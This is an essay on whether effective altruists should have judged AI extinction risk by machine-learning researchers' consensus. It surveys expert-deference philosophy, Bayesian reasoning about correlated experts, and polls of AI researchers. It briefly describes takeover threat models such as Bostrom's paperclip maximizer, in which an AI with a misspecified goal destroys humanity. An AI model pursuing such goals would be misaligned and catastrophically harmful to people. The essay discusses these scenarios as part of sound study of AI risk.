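# Whether effective altruists should have judged AI risk by the consensus of machine-learning researchers

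## The dispute over whose judgement of AI risk to trust

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and working time. Its members compare causes such as malaria, factory farming and pandemics, and support those where they think they will achieve most. Between about 2011 and 2016, they had to decide how seriously to take a stranger cause, the risk that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Few of them had worked in AI, so much of the argument was about whom to believe. They could ask the researchers who build AI systems, trust the famous scientists and entrepreneurs who had begun to warn of the danger, or work through the reasoning themselves.

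The charity evaluator GiveWell had a large part in that decision. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded it in 2007 to find charities with proven, cost-effective programmes, and in 2011 they started a side project, GiveWell Labs, for causes where such proof is unavailable. GiveWell Labs grew into the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit known mainly for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among the groups asking for donors' support. It wanted to work out how to give a very powerful AI goals acceptable to people, and it later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. The most detailed statement of the worry was *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

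AI risk usually means the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. In its simplest form, the claim is that people may one day build machines much more capable than themselves, that the future would then depend on those machines' goals, and that a badly chosen goal could kill everyone. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) retells Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which an AI that manages a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible and converts the Earth into paperclips. The AI does this because its designers specified the wrong goal, not because it hates or misunderstands people.

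The sums at stake were small at first. In 2015 MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell, so the $10 million that Elon Musk gave for research that January would have funded both for five years. But a donor who took the claim seriously might give MIRI money that would otherwise have bought mosquito nets, and a mathematics graduate might choose a different career. Open Philanthropy's scarcest resource was senior staff time. AI researchers had to decide whether any of this belonged on their own agenda.

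### From 2010 to 2016

GiveWell's followers asked about the Singularity Institute well before GiveWell had any programme for such causes. Karnofsky answered them in June 2010, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He thought AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and regretted that so many people laughed the subject off, but he also thought the Institute was a weak choice for donations.

In May 2012 Karnofsky set out his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Most of the critique concerned the Institute's reasoning, but he also wrote that if the Institute had argued such enormous claims well, it ought to have won "more impressive endorsements than it has" (Karnofsky 2012). Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Karnofsky answered that he had seen no statement on record in which either man agreed with the Institute's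 specific views.

Endorsements of a sort came within three years. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, and Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned publicly that superintelligent machines might end the human race. On 2 January 2015, about 70 researchers gathered in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a three-day conference on AI safety. The host, the Future of Life Institute, then issued an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Musk announced his $10 million donation within days, as Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recounts. By the end of the month, Bill Gates had said he was concerned too.

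GiveWell published its overview of the subject that August. On 6 May 2016, Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced that Open Philanthropy planned to make AI risk a major priority for the year. Four months later, his *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) explained that he had misread the experts' silence.

### A moving demand for authority

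While GiveWell was still forming its view, the public argument over AI risk was turning into an argument over credentials. In May 2015, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, described the change in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. When he first took an interest in the subject, around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone believed it "besides random Internet crackpots". Then Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, along with Oxford philosophers, cosmologists and technology investors. People now replied that a few academics and businessmen might believe it, but never the real experts in the field.

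Alexander had taken a side in this dispute, and his two lines of dialogue condensed many conversations. But the later reply is easy to document. In Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), Erik Sofge contrasted the worries of Gates, Musk and Hawking with the views of "genuine A.I. researchers", whom he said he had chosen for their work in machine learning, not their opinions.

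Some critics had wanted to hear from experts in the field all along, which makes it harder to accept that critics simply changed their standards. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written at Open Philanthropy in 2016, Karnofsky recalled that in the early years he had been troubled by the lack of support from people with "relevant-seeming expertise". He had guessed that computer scientists held some strong counterargument they were not bothering to publish. MIRI's supporters understood the demand for expert support. In a 2011 conversation with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) made public, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to MIRI, was already quoting an AI developer at Google who urged colleagues to listen to Yudkowsky. A critic who wanted support from such experts could consistently remain unmoved by Hawking's warning in 2014.

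Alexander made a narrower and more defensible complaint in the comments under his post. Some people dismissed worried AI researchers as biased, since people who expect great things of AI are more likely to enter the field, while others dismissed worried outsiders as ignorant. He wrote that anyone who says both has "ruled out ever trusting anyone". One commenter objected that both groups could be untrustworthy for different reasons. That is true, but someone who takes this view can no longer defer to authority at all and has to decide some other way.

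### Naam and Alexander

Alexander wrote his post in response to *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, a guest post by the novelist Ramez Naam on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Naam had once managed AI researchers at Microsoft but did not count himself as one. He observed that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers either, and quoted four people who were: Oren Etzioni, Michael Littman, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. The year before, he had instead argued on the merits, in two essays disputing that superhuman AI was close. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, had also answered him on the merits, comparing the question to a chain of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

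The four quotations address Bostrom's claim less directly than they seem to. Littman called it unrealistic to imagine computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us", Ng doubted that the field was on a path to sentience, and Etzioni denied that intelligence brings a will of its own. The paperclip machine could be dangerous without being sentient or rebelling, so someone could agree with all three remarks and still worry about it.

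Alexander replied with his own list of about a dozen names, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. To qualify, a researcher needed high standing in the field and several strong statements about an approaching "singularity" (runaway technological change that leaves human intelligence behind), about extreme risk, or both. The list therefore included people who expected superhuman machines but did not fear them, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomed them as humanity's heirs. A handful of eminent names is enough to refute the statement that no real expert is worried, but the list could not show what share of the field such people made up. Naam's four names could not show that either, and Popular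 Science gave no count when it put the deeply worried researchers "in the extreme minority".

Alexander mostly argued that the two sides disagreed less than the lists implied, and he did not want to win by having the longer list. The sceptics, as he read them, kept saying that human-level AI is nowhere near and that calls to ban AI research are foolish. He agreed with both points and said that the leaders of the AI-risk movement did too. In his account, both sides accepted that a few bright people could start on the problem and that nobody should panic, and they differed mainly in which point they stressed. LeCun, the most vocal of the sceptics, had said that even a "very unlikely and very far" danger called for thought and precautionary measures. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had said that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist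 who helped with the Puerto Rico letter, told Popular Science that the question was a job for "a few people". The Future of Life Institute was pleased with Alexander's reading. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) summed it up as agreement that "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

This agreement shows that the press had exaggerated the quarrel. But effective altruists were asking whether AI risk deserved money and careers that could go to malaria instead. LeCun's remark does little to answer that, because nearly anyone will agree that two or three people should look into a possible catastrophe. Alexander acknowledged that "very serious differences" remained over how quickly to act, mostly because some people expected a sudden leap from human-level to superhuman AI that would leave no time to prepare. His readers disagreed about the source of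 the dispute. In *SSC Discussion* (2015), a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter attributed it to different forecasts of when strong AI would arrive, and another replied that most doubters he met did not believe an AI would want to hurt anyone.

### Three tests

The exchange drew on three ways for a non-specialist to judge AI risk. The first is to poll everyone qualified in AI, or a fair sample of them. Naam and Sofge appealed to the result of such a poll without having taken one. The second is to trust eminent outsiders, on the theory that people as able as Hawking or Gates do not endorse nonsense. The third is to examine the premises of the argument and the steps between them, regardless of who endorses the conclusion.

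People who prefer different tests often fail to address each other's arguments. In 2016 Etzioni surveyed AI researchers and presented the answers as a refutation of Bostrom. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, argued that Etzioni was "not even addressing" the reason Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been influential, which was its explanation rather than the surveys it cited. Etzioni presumably thought a philosopher's explanation counted for little if the people who knew the technology did not accept it.

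### How likely, and how worthwhile

All three tests are easy to misuse in the same way. People use them to judge whether AI risk is real, then treat the result as an answer to whether anyone should work on it. Whether to investigate the risk or pay for research depends on several quantities besides its probability. Suppose that *p* is the probability of an AI catastrophe, *r* the fraction of that probability a research programme would remove, and *V* the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. The programme is then worth roughly *p* × *r* × *V*, and it should be funded only if no other use of the same money would do more good. A survey of AI researchers is evidence about *p*, and perhaps about *r*, but not particularly about *V* or about how much good the money would do if spent on, say, mosquito nets.

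So the case for action can be strong even if *p* is modest. If *p* were 1 per cent and a programme removed a thousandth of it, the chance of averting a catastrophe would be one in 100,000, which in a world of seven billion people would save 70,000 lives on average. These figures are invented, and the ease of inventing them is a problem. Some supporters of the Singularity Institute argued that the stakes were so high that even an infinitesimal chance of success was good enough. Karnofsky rejected that reasoning in 2012 and noted that the Institute's most prominent figures did too.

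A high *p* does not settle the matter either, because there may be nothing useful to do yet. Commenters raised this objection after Alexander broke the case for AI risk into five steps in a 2015 follow-up on Slate Star Codex: humanity will eventually build human-level AI if it survives; far more capable AI will follow; human existence will then depend on that AI's goals; useful research is possible now; and it is unwise to wait. He gave each of the first three steps a probability above 95 per cent and each of the last two around 50 per cent. The commenters mostly left the first three unchallenged and disputed the last two. They ended up debating the analogy that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box.

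None of the five steps gives the probability of a catastrophe, so a reader could accept them all and still think one improbable. The third step, for example, is that everything will depend on the machines' goals, which leaves open how likely people are to get those goals wrong.

GiveWell's 2015 overview distinguished between whether the risks would materialize and whether they were worth preparing for. GiveWell had looked for good arguments that they were not worth preparing for, which it called "distinct from saying that they won't necessarily materialize", and found little that convinced it. The following year, Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a globally catastrophic accident did not seem highly likely to him, but he still committed more senior staff time to the cause. By contrast, AI researchers in a survey discussed in Bayesian Investor's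 *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017) were divided over whether the problem was important to work on, even though they gave extremely bad outcomes a 5 per cent chance.

The economist Scott Sumner, writing on Econlib in March 2017, treated the existence of competing lists of experts on AI risk as evidence. He argued that in economics, long lists of experts on both sides of a question mean that nobody knows the answer, and that if the same was true of a threat to human existence, he was "very worried". He did not think he was competent to say what to do about it.

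## When a layperson has reason to defer to experts

Sumner faced two groups of apparent experts who disagreed, and he did not know enough to settle the matter himself. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Alvin Goldman gave the problem its usual form in *Experts* (2001), where he asked whether people who remain novices can ever have good reason to trust one expert over another. John Hardwig, another philosopher, had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman was less pessimistic, arguing that a novice may not share an expert's reasons for a conclusion but may still have grounds for thinking those reasons are good.

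Deference means adopting another person's belief, or moving towards it, because of who holds it rather than the reasons given. It makes most sense when that person is an expert on the question. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions in it. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence on a question and what leading researchers think of it, but may have the wrong answer. In 2015 someone could be excellent at training neural networks, the layered statistical models behind modern AI, without being an expert on AI risk in either sense.

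### Five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge experts: the arguments the experts present, agreement from other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" who can rate the experts' competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. For AI risk in 2015, some of these were much easier to find than others.

Bostrom's book contained many arguments, but an expert's argument usually rests on premises that a novice cannot check, so Goldman suggests watching how the debate goes. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other does not, the first probably knows more, even if the novice cannot tell whether the answers are right. This works only if the two sides engage with each other, and they had barely begun to. The short quotations in Naam's post hardly addressed Bostrom's argument. A novice could take this as a win for Bostrom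 or as a sign that busy people had not bothered to reply.

The evidence of agreement from other experts was mainly Naam's and Alexander's rival lists, plus the surveys Bostrom had cited. Both sides had many formal credentials, which Goldman treats as a kind of appraisal by meta-experts. But these credentials were in AI research, and no university awarded credentials in predicting catastrophes.

An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Such evidence helps most when only one side has something to gain, but in the AI dispute both sides did. MIRI depended on donors who believed in the danger, and AI researchers had built careers on the technology said to be dangerous.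 A bias shared by a whole field is even harder to detect, because the colleagues who might vouch for an expert have it too.

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction that an eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Only an astronomer can assess it now, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it was right. A forecaster who is repeatedly right has earned some trust. By 2015, nobody had been able to check forecasts of human extinction from AI in this way, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to check them. AI researchers had an impressive record of building things, but whether that record carries over to judging dangers is a separate question.

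### Criteria for trusting scientists

Elizabeth Anderson turned similar ideas into a checklist in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She wanted anyone with a high-school education and web access to be able to use it. A layperson checks a scientist's expertise, honesty and "epistemic responsibility", meaning a willingness to answer to other inquirers, and then checks whether the trustworthy experts agree.

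Anderson's scale of expertise has eight levels, running from laypeople through scientists in other fields to active researchers and the leaders of the field. To use it, a reader must already know which field the question belongs to. If the field is AI, LeCun and Russell are near the top and Hawking, a scientist from another field, is on the third level. If the field is the study of risks from advanced AI, the people at the top levels in 2015 were a handful of researchers at places like MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, many of whom had taken up the subject because it already worried them. Much of the quarrel over "real experts" was about which field to use, and Anderson did not design her scale to settle that.

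Anderson's test of responsibility is more useful here. She imagines someone who denies evolution and says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of them leading to the modern whale, and the denier repeats the claim. A layperson who knows nothing about fossils can see that this is no answer. A layperson in 2015 could have judged the remarks about sentience in Naam's post in the same way. But the test applies only where the two sides have verifiably engaged with each other, and a researcher who gave a journalist one quotation may never have read Bostrom's book. Anderson also marks people down for publicising their ideas before making their case to experts, which would have counted against Yudkowsky, who had argued much of his case on blogs.

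To judge whether experts agree, Anderson recommends reviews of the published research, fair surveys of representative experts, and reports by leaders in the field. Climate science easily meets this standard. In one review she cites, 75 per cent of papers endorsed or took for granted that humans are changing the climate, and none rejected it. AI risk had no comparable literature in 2015, and the Puerto Rico letter called for research without asserting that catastrophe was likely. Signed statements can also mislead people about how far experts agree. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes experts as deeply divided, but recounts how the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, responded to a 2023 statement on extinction risk as if it were their shared assessment. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until there is a consensus.

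Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing!*, doubts that novices can apply such criteria well enough to settle a live dispute. A well-prepared industry spokesman may outperform a real expert in debate. An outsider also can't tell whether scientists agree for independent reasons without knowing how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another, which itself takes expertise. Levy thinks people mostly use the criteria to extend trust that they already have. The AI dispute fits this pattern. Using the same criteria, a reader who already trusted Yudkowsky could find his critics unresponsive, while a reader who already trusted Ng could find Yudkowsky unaccountable.

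### The case against thinking for oneself

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), Michael Huemer argues against the obvious alternative to the hard task of choosing between experts, which is to study the arguments and decide for oneself. He compares three strategies for someone who wants true beliefs on a controversial subject: accept what most experts think, assess the evidence oneself, or suspend judgement. Suppose you can use only one of two measuring instruments, one right 80 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. You would use the better one, and Huemer sees no reason to choose differently if the worse instrument is your own mind.

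On this argument, a layperson who studies a question on which experts agree gains nothing by reaching their conclusion, and is probably wrong if they reach a different one. When experts disagree, people with more knowledge and more time have failed to converge, so a layperson has little reason to expect to do better and should suspend judgement. Huemer also describes a conscientious student who has passed a course in critical thinking, studied a hard problem in moral philosophy and reached a firm conclusion. Few professors would adopt that conclusion on the student's word. But if the student's methods are too unreliable for a professor to trust, it is unclear why the student should trust them. The same question could be asked about a donor who has formed a view of AI risk by reading *Superintelligence* over a weekend.

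Huemer argues against a compromise in which the layperson weighs the experts' opinions together with a personal assessment. He says the personal assessment deserves so little weight that it is hardly worth the trouble, and that people are tempted to give it too much. His position is close to what effective altruists later discussed as epistemic modesty.

However, Huemer defines experts as people who are well informed about the issue in dispute and have spent considerable time studying it. A researcher who had worked on computer vision for decades but had barely considered AI risk would not qualify. He also allows that thinking for oneself can be the better strategy if bias makes the experts worse than ordinary people at weighing the arguments, or if most of them have not seriously tried to weigh them. The second exception could well have applied to AI risk, and Karnofsky did later decide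 that he had misread the experts' silence. But people have a motive to believe that those who disagree with them have not seriously considered the arguments, so the claim needs evidence.

Anderson and Huemer would therefore both have told a layperson in 2015 to suspend judgement about AI risk, because experts were so divided on it. That is reasonable advice about what to believe, but a donor still has to decide where to give, and that requires at least a rough probability and some idea of how much an expert's opinion should change it.

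### What one expert's dismissal is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false.

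Here is an example with invented figures. A donor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI risk is real. She believes that 60 per cent of experts would dismiss the risk if it were real, perhaps because they had not thought about it much, and that 90 per cent would dismiss it if it were not. She asks one expert, chosen at random, who dismisses it. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds, so her odds that the risk is real fall from 1:9 to 2:27, and her probability falls from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent.

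The drop is small because the expert would probably have said the same thing whether or not the risk was real. An expert who took the risk seriously would have changed her estimate much more. On her figures, 40 per cent of experts would take it seriously if it were real and only 10 per cent if it were not. That is a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises her estimate from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent. The names on Alexander's and Naam's lists should have changed her estimate much less than an expert chosen at random, because both men could probably have found examples in either case.

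The figures also affect how the donor should read a poll. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, restates a classical result about voting: as a group of independent voters grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. In the example, experts are right 90 per cent of the time if there is no risk but only 40 per cent of the time if there is one. A large poll would therefore show a majority dismissing the risk in both cases, so learning that "most experts dismiss it" would tell her almost nothing. She should look instead at the size of the majority, because she expects about 60 dismissals in 100 if the risk is real and 90 if it is not. If the experts judge independently, 77 or fewer dismissals would be evidence that the risk is real, and 78 or more would be evidence that it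 is not. But nobody knows the true rates of dismissal, and people who disagree about them will read the same poll in opposite ways.

The donor's own view of the arguments can enter through the prior, though some philosophers would exclude it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, an article about when people should believe AI systems, sets out the two main positions. On the first, an authority's verdict replaces the layperson's own reasons, because mixing in a less reliable judgement can only lower accuracy. On the second, which Lange prefers, the layperson weighs the verdict alongside those reasons. If an authority has an excellent track record, the likelihood ratio is so extreme that the prior hardly matters, and the two positions nearly coincide. They diverge when nobody knows how reliable the authority is, as was the case with AI risk.

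### A hundred opinions that count as five

Suppose the donor hears 100 dismissals and treats each as independent evidence. She multiplies her odds by two thirds 100 times, and her probability falls from 10 per cent to below one in a billion billion. Agreement among 100 people who attend the same conferences does not justify that much certainty.

Goldman illustrates the problem with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, you learn nothing more from his followers' opinions, however many followers he has. The same is true if a second expert agrees with the first only 80 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent, but does so just as often when the first is wrong as when the first is right. The second opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 1. It would add evidence only if the second expert would sometimes have caught the first one's mistake.

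Most experts are neither clones nor strangers. To measure the cases in between, suppose that *n* experts each estimate a quantity, that their errors all have the same variance *v* (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and that any two experts' errors have correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. The variance of the average of their estimates is *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*. For independent experts it would be *v* / *n*. The number of independent experts who would do as well as the actual group is therefore

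effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) credits this result to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, it gives the equivalent of 100 / 20.8, or about five, independent experts.

| Experts asked | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 |
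|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

However many experts join, the effective number of independent experts never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation among them. At a correlation of 0.2, the first ten experts count as 3.6 independent ones, and the next 990 add only 1.4.

The formula concerns averages, but Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derived the same expression for experts who state probabilities, assuming that their log-odds follow a bell curve. In one example, two slightly overconfident experts put the chance of an event at 70 and 80 per cent, and the prior is 50 per cent. The combined estimate is 76 per cent if the experts are nearly duplicates, with a correlation of 0.95, but 88 per cent if they are independent, because each then reinforces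 the other. Kahn also simulated panels of up to ten experts and found that a method that wrongly assumed independence got sharply worse as the correlation and the number of experts rose. Applied loosely to the donor's 100 dismissals, the discount for correlation leaves her with a probability of about 1.6 per cent, which is low but not absurd.

A majority of 100 experts whose verdicts have a pairwise correlation of 0.2 can be right more often than a majority of five independent experts. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example in which all the experts copy a single verdict one time in five and otherwise judge independently, which produces that correlation. If each expert is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority of 100 is right about 94 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for five independent experts. But when the 100 are copying, their majority is no more reliable than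 one expert, and a donor with a single question to settle may not be able to tell whether they are copying.

The 0.2 is an assumption, and nobody could have measured the true figure for AI risk, but there is some evidence from other subjects. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 40 panels, each with at least ten experts, who had forecast quantities whose true values were known or later became known. He found an average correlation between experts of 0.39, based on where the truth fell within each expert's stated range. By the formula, a panel with that correlation, however large, would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6 independent experts. He also found that agreement within a panel did not predict how well the panel performed.

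Broomell and Budescu report higher figures, such as 0.60 among managers and sales staff forecasting advertising pages at *Time* magazine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. But these are correlations between judgements, not between errors. Two perfect forecasters would always agree, so a high correlation between judgements may only show that both forecasters are accurate.

### Where shared errors come from

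Broomell and Budescu model an expert's judgement as a weighted combination of several cues plus some random error. Two experts' judgements become more alike when the cues point to the same conclusion, which matters most in the model, and when the experts weight the cues similarly. Random error makes the judgements less alike. Combining many experts' judgements therefore tends to cancel out individual carelessness, but does little to correct a mistake that everyone learned from the same source.

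People with the same training learn to weigh evidence in the same way. In 2015, nearly all machine-learning researchers had learned from coursework and daily experience how often AI systems failed at simple things. If the limits of current systems were a poor guide to the dangers of later ones, most of the field would have made the same mistake, and polling more researchers would not have helped. An outsider with different training might have added more. According to a model by Robin Hogarth that Broomell and Budescu discuss, adding a less accurate expert whose judgements differ from the group's can be better than adding a more accurate one who thinks like everyone else.

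Experts can also share a mistake because they have read, or failed to read, the same work. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Many sceptics may share a gap in their knowledge, but it may also be that worried people seek the literature out, and a survey taken a decade later cannot establish what researchers knew in 2015. Many of those who were worried had learned the argument from Bostrom or Yudkowsky, so if those two had made the same mistake, many of their readers could easily have repeated it.

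Experts also copy one another. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites experimental work in which people who could see each other's predictions gave more similar answers, and notes that this can hurt the crowd's performance. A researcher whom a journalist asks about AI risk may well repeat what a famous colleague recently said.

But an expert's opinion can still be evidence when other experts have influenced it. Levy points out that scientists could not work without relying on one another, and Goldman describes a second expert who listens to the first one's reasons, looks for objections the first had missed, and agrees only after finding that they fail. The second expert's agreement adds weight to the first opinion. So a donor in 2015 would have learned more from a researcher who had read Bostrom's argument and looked for flaws in it than from several who had only heard that their colleagues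 thought it was silly.

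## What polls of AI researchers measured

In 2016, a donor who wanted to know what the whole field thought of AI risk had few polls to consult. The oldest dated from the early 1970s, when the computer scientist Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American researchers working in or near machine intelligence. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote his short account of the answers. One question concerned the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it thought the risk negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie did not report how many people answered, but some experts were worried decades before the Singularity Institute existed.

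Most later polls were about timing. In 2006, the organisers of a Dartmouth College conference for the 50th anniversary of AI research asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 per cent said never and 41 per cent said it would take more than 50 years. Respondents to two small polls at specialist meetings, 21 people in 2009 and 35 in 2011, expected much faster progress. They typically gave even odds of something like human-level AI by the middle of the century.

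In 2011 and 2012, Alexander Kruel sent AI researchers a list of questions, including how likely badly designed AI was to cause human extinction, and posted the replies on LessWrong. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who later appeared on Scott Alexander's list, replied that the chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI might be 5 per cent or might be 50 per cent, and that nobody had a good estimate. Kruel's posts showed how individual researchers reasoned. But he chose whom to ask and could publish only the replies he received, so the posts couldn't show how much of the field agreed with Legg.

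### Whose 18 per cent

The first poll to ask a larger group about catastrophe was the one Bostrom cited in *Superintelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller invited 549 people and received 170 replies. Two of the four groups they invited came from conferences, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and the other on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The other two were members of a Greek professional association for published AI researchers and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

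| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom asked all respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, would exist one day. Respondents then divided 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave the worst outcome 18 per cent.

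The 18 per cent figure is an average of the probabilities respondents gave, not the share of experts who expect a catastrophe, as press accounts have sometimes claimed. The average would be the same if all 170 respondents had answered 18 per cent, in which case none would expect a catastrophe, or if 18 in every 100 had been certain of one and the rest had seen no risk. The figure is also conditional on the machines existing, but that matters less because only 4 per cent of respondents said the chance of such machines would never reach one half.

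The mix of groups matters more. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) points out that the AGI conferences supplied over 40 per cent of the replies. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the AGI meetings, so about two thirds of the respondents knew who was asking. The invitation also mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book. Weighted by number of replies, the average probability of existential catastrophe was about 22 per cent among the conference-goers and about 7 per cent among the other two groups. A donor who wanted only the most eminent researchers' view would have had a figure of 8 per cent, based on 29 replies.

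Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but by their own account the vast majority of people at the AGI conferences did technical work and were set apart by their commitment to pursuing general AI. The philosophy conference attracted many critics of large claims about AI progress, yet its participants still put the chance of catastrophe at 18 per cent, so enthusiasm for AI can't explain the whole gap. The philosophers may have known the argument for AI risk better than the engineers did, or known less about the machines, and the poll results don't show which.

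### A question about dates

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 the AAAI, the field's main American society, sent an anonymous survey question for Etzioni to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for a long record of significant work. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the question. Etzioni gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

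Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41 per cent. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and published the result in September as evidence that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known researchers concerned about AI risk as evidence that experts were not concerned. That answer would also have fitted Bostrom's views, because he had written that the experts in his surveys gave too little weight to late arrival dates. Dafoe and Russell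 noted that the same answers would have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

They also had a figure for danger from Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which more than half of the most-cited researchers who responded gave at least a 15 per cent chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad. This majority is a share of experts, unlike the 18 per cent, but it includes outcomes well short of extinction and comes from 29 respondents.

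Dafoe and Russell were right that predicting when superintelligence will arrive is different from judging how dangerous it will be. Someone can expect it in 60 years and think that it will probably kill everyone, or expect it in 15 and look forward to it. Etzioni's format also concealed how likely respondents thought an early arrival was, which was what a donor most needed to know about the dates. A fellow who saw a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still have ticked "more than 25 years" as the likelier answer.

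Etzioni's poll did reach nearly three times as many eminent researchers as Müller and Bostrom had, with a better response rate, and its answers were evidence against any claim made to donors that superintelligence was imminent. In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should use data to assess statements about the risk of AI and that his article had offered some. But those data were about timing, so they could weaken the case for AI risk only for someone who thought that a distant danger needs no preparation. Dafoe and Russell asked whether Etzioni would apply that view to climate change.

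### Concern without urgency

A better survey was already under way. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, and her colleagues sent it to 1,634 researchers who had presented work at major machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The results appeared in 2017, too late to inform Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI risk a priority but soon enough to check what a donor who deferred to researchers should have concluded. Assuming that high-level machine intelligence would exist, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, which is the figure that puzzled Bayesian Investor.
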